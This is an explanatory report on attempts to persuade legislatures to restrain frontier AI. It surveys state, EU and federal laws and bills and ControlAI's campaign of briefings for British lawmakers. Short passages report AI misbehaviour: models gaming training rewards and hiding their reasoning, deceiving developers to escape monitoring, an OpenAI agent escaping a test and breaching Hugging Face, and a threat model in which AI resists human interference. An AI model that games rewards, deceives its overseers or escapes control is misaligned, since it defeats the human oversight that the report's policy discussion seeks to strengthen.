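# Persuading legislatures to restrain AI development for safety reasons

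## What would it mean for a legislature to restrain AI development?

A legislature restrains AI development when it passes a binding rule that slows, pauses, forbids or sets conditions on the building of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bills often identify these models by the computing power used to train them or by their developer's revenue. Advocates of such rules include computer scientists, campaigners, some elected politicians and, at times, the heads of AI companies. They fear that AI systems will become more capable than people and escape human control.

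Much AI legislation has nothing to do with this fear. In September 2026, the US House of Representatives prepared to vote on who should pay for data centres' electricity, while proposals for a federal power to shut down AI systems were still at an early stage, according to Scripps News' *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. Such a law may matter a good deal to the industry, but it leaves developers free to train whatever models they like.

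### The argument for restraint

The safety argument for restraint has four steps. AI capabilities are growing and will probably pass the human level. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Competing developers cannot safely slow down alone while they wait for a solution, because rivals would overtake them. A rule therefore has to bind all of them. Critics dispute different steps of this argument.

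In a *Written statement* to US senators, Malo Bourgon (2023) argued that once scientists automate a mental task such as chess, machines soon surpass people at it for good. Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI, expected the same for scientific research, persuasion and the pursuit of power. Later events have favoured this view. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by mid-2026 models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An unreleased version of Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI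 models* mentions the proof among the signs of how far unreleased systems have advanced.

The critics who reject this step come largely from the intellectual left. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, a critical survey of left-wing writing, quotes the novelist Cory Doctorow describing AI as "just a word guessing program" and finds much the same claim in several left-wing magazines. Language models do produce text by predicting words, but this does not mean their abilities must stay small, and the results of 2026 leave little support for that inference.

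Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the alignment problem to Congress in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* describes modern models as circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the output is good. Nobody designs their inner workings or can properly read them. If a developer states an objective badly, the system pursues it as stated rather than as intended. Social media algorithms set to maximise clicks, for example, learned to manipulate their users. Language models also learn by imitating human writing, so they may absorb human goals that no one chose or can inspect. A capable enough system with the wrong goal could block human interference, gather resources and deceive people about its intentions.

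Russell spoke of potential catastrophe, including human extinction. Bourgon called extinction the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they solve alignment. Neither could point in 2023 to a system that came close to posing such a threat, and Bourgon conceded that none did. Employees of AI companies have since raised similar worries. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who see a widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it. According to Daily Sabah's summary of that report, models trained with rewards for passing tests learn to game the rewards, and the most advanced ones increasingly conceal their reasoning. The accounts are mostly anonymous, and the insiders disagree about what to do, with some thinking the problem fixable and others wanting training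 to stop.

In September 2026, President Donald Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disagrees with the advocates of a halt, but he accepts that the risk is serious and believes that developers can build AI safely if they take enough time.

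The claim that no developer can slow down alone rests on a collective action problem, and Anthropic is the best-known example. Its original 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The head of Google DeepMind has voiced a similar concern, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

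The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, though it also suits a company that earns more by carrying on. Some unilateral slowing is clearly possible, though the delay Amodei announced in November 2026 was far short of an open-ended halt. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

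Many opponents of a slowdown apply the logic of competition to countries. In October 2026, Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both said that slowing AI development was not an option. "China's not going to stop," Guthrie argued (MeriTalk, *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*). These critics can accept every claim about capabilities and alignment and still oppose a slowdown, because a national law binds only the developers within its reach. Amodei also calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, but he asks Congress for a slower pace. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, that even this milder request has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

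Another objection to binding rules concerns their side effects. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written in 2023 for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank took the risk of extinction seriously but warned that badly designed regulation could entrench the leading companies and deprive society of benefits in medicine, education and science.

Advocates have answers to the point about China. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* describes a proposal by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to pair an American pause with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty". Casar adds that a pause in the United States would slow both countries, because Chinese developers currently train their models on American ones. Bourgon's answer was to control hardware, since frontier training needs large numbers of scarce chips. Governments could track these chips, confine them to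 monitored data centres and withhold them from countries that refuse to join an agreement. Both plans depend on one state being able to check what another does with its computers, and Bourgon was still asking Congress to fund research on how to do that.

### How the Senate heard it in 2023

Russell testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Amodei and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Russell asked for a new federal agency to license AI providers and keep a register of hardware, systems and possibly large training runs. The burden of proving safety would fall on providers, as it does on makers of aircraft and medicines. Russell pointed out that a restaurant needs about ten permits to open, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year.

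In his written testimony, Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only systems that threaten human existence. The proposed rules therefore targeted behaviour that an inspector could recognise. A system that copied itself or broke into other computers would have to come off the market, and every provider would need a working way to shut down its system and any copies of it.

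The senators were receptive, though not always for the witnesses' reasons. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows the Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, favouring licences, outside testing and a new regulator. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, spoke mainly about workers, children, consumers and the power of large technology companies, and wanted citizens to be able to sue. He also complained of "absolutely zero movement" in bringing meaningful technology bills to a vote. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, praised the work so far as bipartisan and warned that without quick action it could give way to partisanship and inaction.

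Bourgon spoke on 6 December 2023 at one of the closed-door forums that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held that autumn. The session's title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and its participants, partly listed in Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023), included a trade union official and a venture capitalist. Bourgon asked for much more than Russell had, proposing a worldwide ban on smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe, with no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. As interim steps, Bourgon proposed compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, clearer liability for damage, and a government power to stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

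Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, urged the opposite course at the same forum. Omaar argued in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control, and that policymakers should stay clear-eyed about such claims when they are grandiose and uncertain. Schumer (2023), the majority leader, took a middle position in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*. He endorsed enforceable guardrails against a "race to the bottom" and a federal role in alignment research, but did not mention a halt.

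### Degrees of restraint

The requests of 2023 already covered most of the range that legislatures now consider. From weakest to strongest, it runs roughly as follows.

| Degree | What the law requires of a developer |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks |
| Independent audit | Let outside experts test its models and check its safety practices |
| Liability | Pay for the damage its systems cause |
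| Licensing | Obtain permission before it trains or releases a frontier model |
| Temporary pause | Stop advancing its most capable models until a stated condition is met, such as the arrival of safety rules |
| Permanent ban | Never build or deploy a defined class of system |

The order is only approximate. Unlimited liability could deter a developer more than an easily obtained licence would, and an audit is close to licensing if the government can block a model that fails. Proposals also combine different degrees of restraint. Amodei's outline of November 2026 combines outside testing and a government veto with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would combine a pause on advanced development with a permanent ban on superintelligence. A "kill switch" requirement obliges developers to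 keep a way to shut a system down. It restrains how they run a model but hardly limits whether they may build it, so Lieu can support one while opposing any slowdown.

The strongest measures are the hardest to draft, for the reason Russell gave. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. The summary of the Sanders and Casar bill, as WLRN quotes it, also covers systems that "match" human performance, so the ban would apply considerably earlier.

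### Why advocates want a law

Company promises came first. In July 2023 seven leading developers made safety commitments at the White House, and within days Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Russell noted that the companies had promised only to give several dangers "significant attention". Bourgon thought the money at stake would overwhelm voluntary policies anyway, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge supports part of that prediction.

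Voluntary policies have still achieved something. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said its old policy had forced it to build better defences against the misuse of its AI to make weapons, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. The company also acknowledged that the federal government had acted slowly and that its danger thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act.

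An executive order binds more firmly than a promise, but it lasts only as long as presidents want it to. President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Bourgon observed that the order required developers to report the results of safety tests without clearly requiring them to run any, which gave them a reason not to test. A statute, by contrast, stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Trump has argued that the government already has enough authority over AI companies. Advocates of restraint object that a president may leave that authority unused.

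A political party can also adopt such rules as its own position, in its platform or in its leaders' demands, whether or not they become law. This party-level restraint binds no developer, but it can affect which bills get a hearing once the party holds a majority. Casar's proposed ban is not party-level restraint, because Lieu, a fellow Democrat, opposes it.

### How a bill becomes law

In the US Congress, a bill normally goes first to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend it or let it die by taking no action. If the committee approves the bill, the leaders of the chamber decide whether the full chamber considers it. A simple majority can pass it in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote because of the filibuster. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president then signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote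 in each chamber.

Britain has fewer obstacles of this kind. The government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable. The House of Lords can revise and delay most bills but cannot block them indefinitely, and royal assent is a formality. A British government that wants to restrain AI developers can therefore usually pass a law to do so, but backbenchers can rarely pass one that the government opposes. An American president who wants such a law needs both chambers of Congress to pass it, and the other party may control them.

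## What have legislatures been asked to do, and what have they passed?

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The US Congress had passed none, though its members had proposed measures ranging from published safety plans to a permanent ban backed by prison terms. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. Tam reported in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field, that the federal frontier bills had not become law as of late November.

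Under most of these measures, who is regulated depends on how many arithmetic operations are used to train a model. European law uses a threshold of 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Most American measures use 10^26, ten times as many.

### The California bill that failed

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have forbidden the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have needed yearly outside audits from 2026, and the state attorney general could have sued those who broke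 the rules. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power and on auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

The bill divided both the AI industry and the Democratic Party. Rachael Myrow's 2024 radio report *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* quoted the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng, who objected that makers of a general-purpose technology could not be sure what the law required of them. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thought the bill was well intentioned but ill informed. Elon Musk defended it, arguing that AI should be regulated like any other product that could endanger the public.

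California's Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and both chambers approved an amended text in late August by margins of roughly three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

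Newsom's objection about size cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations. The bills differed more in what they required of developers. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, does not ban the release of unreasonably risky models, and places no requirements on computing suppliers. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, according to CSIS, so developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Before Newsom signed SB 53, a panel he had commissioned after the veto recommended transparency as a foundation for safety research.

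### What has become law

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $3 million for a repeat violation | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
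| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Extra duties above 10^25 operations | Test the model; assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025 |

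The three state laws share a design, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes in detail. A large developer must publish a framework explaining which capabilities it would regard as catastrophic, how it would reduce the danger, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it decides whether to use a model internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and risks. In California, it must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

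SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so courts can enforce what used to be voluntary promises. But each developer still chooses its own danger thresholds and may change them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and it did not require the company to keep that pledge.

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. It was also weakened before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. An early version required outside evaluations, but CSIS reports that the provision met fierce opposition and was left out of the final text. Illinois was the first of the three states to keep an audit requirement. Unlike a published document alone, an audit can at least show whether a company follows its framework.

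Efforts in other states have been narrower or made less progress. Connecticut's law focuses on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks, according to Tam. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a disclosure bill with the same 10^26 threshold. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

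The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is broader than California's SB 53. A provider of any general-purpose model sold in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk too. The harms covered by the Act include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, as well as mass casualties and property damage. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power that California's attorney general does not have under SB 53.

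European governments have considered delaying parts of the Act, mostly parts that have little to do with frontier development. According to the policy newsletter The Framework (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, broadly agreed in April 2026 to move the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models had been in force since August 2025.

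### What members of Congress have proposed

| Measure | Sponsors | Strongest provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Licensed auditors for the largest developers; emergency suspension of a model | Introduced July; Trahan is revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Government orders to slow or shut down a system | In a House committee since July |
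| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Security review before release | In House committees since November |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Licence before release | Introduced in the Senate in December |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Pause on advanced development; permanent ban on superintelligence | Introduced September |

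Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

**Audits and emergency orders.** The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) called the draft the first comprehensive federal plan for governing AI. It also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research. Its frontier rules resembled California's, but would also have required large developers to hire a government-licensed auditor every six months to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day for a continuing violation. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating model development for three years.

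Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier section as a separate bill. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish reports on its models and report serious incidents.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit.
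- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed auditor to assess its precautions.

This bill closed some gaps in the June draft, which had exempted any developer with less than $50 million in revenue, however large its models. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the draft's definition of a reportable incident also left out models deceiving their developers to escape monitoring. The bill's definition includes such deception, along with any loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt.

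Under the standard that auditors would apply, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. A company could therefore defend a considerable risk by forecasting very large benefits, and nobody can estimate either the benefits or the risk with much confidence. An auditor has some reason to be strict, since it can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard.

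The official in charge may raise the computing threshold as technology changes but may not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, as they have tended to do, some of those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

The bill would allow the commerce secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for 90. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The suspension power is the strongest restraint in the bill, which Obernolte and Trahan otherwise presented as light regulation. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quoted Trahan saying that the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

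Under the July bill, federal rules would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by 4 December.

**A compulsory off switch.** California's lawmakers abandoned the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, and CSIS found no equivalent in the later bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The idea returned in Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

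The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Ordinary fines would reach $2 million a day, and fines for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million.

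Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the breach that preceded it, in which OpenAI's agent escaped during an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends.

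Some proposals would require the government to examine a model before the public can use it. An early example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers who ignored it at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action.

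Gottheimer and Lawler would have the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, review AI models before release. The agency would have 30 days, and another 30 if necessary, to look for capabilities useful in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing a model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that a developer could proceed with the release if the government missed its deadline. A dangerous model could therefore be released because the agency had too few staff to finish the review in time.

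*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which independent organisations would test advanced models and a regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve each one before release. In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, published a framework that would license the companies themselves. Every AI company would need a public charter, renewable every ten years, and Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company" and that Jayapal has not yet introduced it as a bill.

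**A limit on speed.** Requiring approval before release leaves a serious gap if the concern is loss of control, because a company can train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main frontier bills that addresses this directly.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties by acting in unintended ways. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a specified level of human oversight and make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly capabilities grow or on the resources that go into new models. Hashim and colleagues conclude that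 these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people directing the work.

The draft permits a speed limit but doesn't set one, so much depends on how CAISI would use these powers. Most provisions would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Hashim calls the delay the draft's biggest problem. At the recent pace of progress, rules written for one generation of models could easily take effect after those models were obsolete.

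The sponsors call their plan "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy's support makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three, if we count Trahan's revision instead of the July version.

**A pause and a ban.** Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. It would pause development of advanced AI, identified by a threshold of 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

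The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly by capabilities such as planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban also covers systems with "precursor" characteristics. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion would cover existing models, which sometimes deceive people. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a regulator would have to decide how much deception makes a system a precursor to superintelligence.

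Even some allies think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting the risk but wanted "a more measured approach".

### One developer, two training runs

An example illustrates the practical differences. Suppose an American company with $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over the past three years plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It sells its models in Europe and throughout the United States.

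Some bills count cost as well as computing power, so the company needs an estimate. If each of its chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes

3 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 21 million chip-hours.

At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $62 million.

In the European Union, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can start training without permission, but it must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. California, New York and Illinois would impose no frontier duties for this model. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the model, which at $62 million also falls below the Kill Switch Act's cost threshold of $100 million. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the company could not start training until the new department issued its rules, and its executives might risk prison if they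 went ahead before then.

Now suppose the company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $420 million on the same assumptions. The measures would apply as follows.

| Law or bill | Before or during training | Before release or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; assess risks | Test the model and reduce its risks before release |
| California and New York | Keep a published safety framework | Publish a report when it releases the model |
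| Illinois | As in California, with a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Retain a licensed auditor; obey any emergency order | Publish a report when it releases the model |
| American AI Security Act | Nothing | Wait up to 60 days for a security review |
| MONITOR Act | Nothing comparable to a licence | Obtain approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Keep within any limits on growth that CAISI requires | Let government evaluators test the model before anyone uses it, even internally |
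| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stop until the pause ends, then submit a plan | Obtain approval; never build a superintelligent system |

The rows for the American AI Security Act, MONITOR and SAFE assume that the model meets those bills' definitions. It is less clear whether the Kill Switch Act would cover the model. Besides the training-cost requirement, the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. A newly trained model has earned nothing, so the law might not cover it during its first months unless the final rules treat it as a new version of an older product.

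The FRONTIER Act also counts the computing power a developer uses to fine-tune a model after its original training. If the company used another 8 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune the model from the smaller run, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the bill would then cover it.

### Britain and China

Britain has promised a frontier AI law but has not passed one. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer language. Ministers postponed the bill in 2025, first to see what the new Trump administration would do and then in favour of a broader bill that might also cover copyright. Labour has had a large majority since 2024, so a lack of votes is unlikely to explain the delay. In the meantime, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with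 the companies' cooperation.

China regulates AI more tightly than Britain does, though its rules are largely about political content rather than safety. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, which comes close to needing a licence for release. The rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they let a developer train a very powerful model without permission.

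A general AI law appeared in the legislative plans of China's State Council for 2023 and 2024, but the government left it out of the 2025 plan and turned to narrower rules. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a commitment to monitor AI risks and strengthen safety supervision, but did not set a computing threshold or a procedure for stopping a training run.

### Mostly disclosure, and no general pause

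The American laws passed so far mainly require developers to explain their precautions. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills and a framework from Anthropic, and found that the strictest proposals had failed while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. Some of the similarity was deliberate, since Anthropic published its framework as a recommendation to legislators. A company that already publishes a safety policy has little reason to fight a law that requires one, particularly when the law also binds its competitors.

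Europe is a partial exception because it requires model testing and risk reduction as well as disclosure. American states have also begun to move towards independent checks. In addition to the Illinois audits, Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Two months later, the state published recommendations for stronger legislation, including security standards and ways to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

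None of the legislatures discussed here has enacted a general pause on frontier AI development. This claim is most reliable for Congress, the leading American states, the European Union, Britain and China, and less reliable for the rest of the world. Even in the United States, a law could be missed among so many, since an industry economist counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. But a general pause would attract so much attention that an overlooked one is unlikely.

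Several government actions resemble a pause on AI development but are not one. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, but the order concerned privacy, and OpenAI could continue training. According to CSIS, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls restricted who could use those models, but Anthropic could still build more. Hashim and colleagues write that the Trump administration's current approach already resembles approval before release, though it rests on executive action rather than a statute. Local moratoria on data centres limit construction in particular places but do not regulate training.

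Congress has come closer to blocking state regulation of AI than to pausing AI development. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

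## Can individual lawmakers be persuaded?

Lawmakers who know little about AI risk often sign a public warning about it after one meeting. The best evidence comes from Britain, where a small campaign group won the support of more than 100 parliamentarians in just over a year. It is much less clear how far the meetings changed anyone's mind, or how many of these supporters would vote for a restrictive law. In experiments with American state legislators, outside advocates often had no effect.

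### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. Its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In September 2024, ControlAI began asking British parliamentarians to support a short public statement. Its staff had no contacts in Parliament, so they sent unsolicited invitations to a 45-minute briefing and kept writing to those who did not reply.

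García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only their staff attended the other 14. Two ControlAI employees usually took part. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

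Supporters of the statement endorse three claims. The first is that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The second is that specialised AI brings benefits in fields such as medicine, but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third is that Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

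"Extinction" is a bold word for a politician to endorse, but the statement attributes it to experts who did use it, and Labour's manifesto had already promised the law in question. The statement does not mention a ban. ControlAI focused on arguing for one later, as parliamentarians learned more about the subject.

García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that, by mid-May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had attended a briefing supported the statement. The number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 in Westminster, split almost evenly between the two Houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. These later figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. They put the success rate by then at 48.5%, counting only politicians who had not backed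 the statement before their meeting.

García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. The number of supporters then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, and faster after that. Supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

The figures fit this account reasonably well. A rate of 48.5% over about 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, which leaves about 47 supporters who signed without a meeting or before it began. lgonza estimates that constituents' emails explain only five to ten signatures, so word of mouth among colleagues may explain many of the rest. The briefings also seem to have become more successful. If a third of the first 70 led to a signature and nearly half of all 160 did, about 60% of the later ones must have done so, unless many people who attended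 early signed late.

But AI was also changing during those months. García Martínez mentions two outside causes: the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate, and the visible speed of AI progress.

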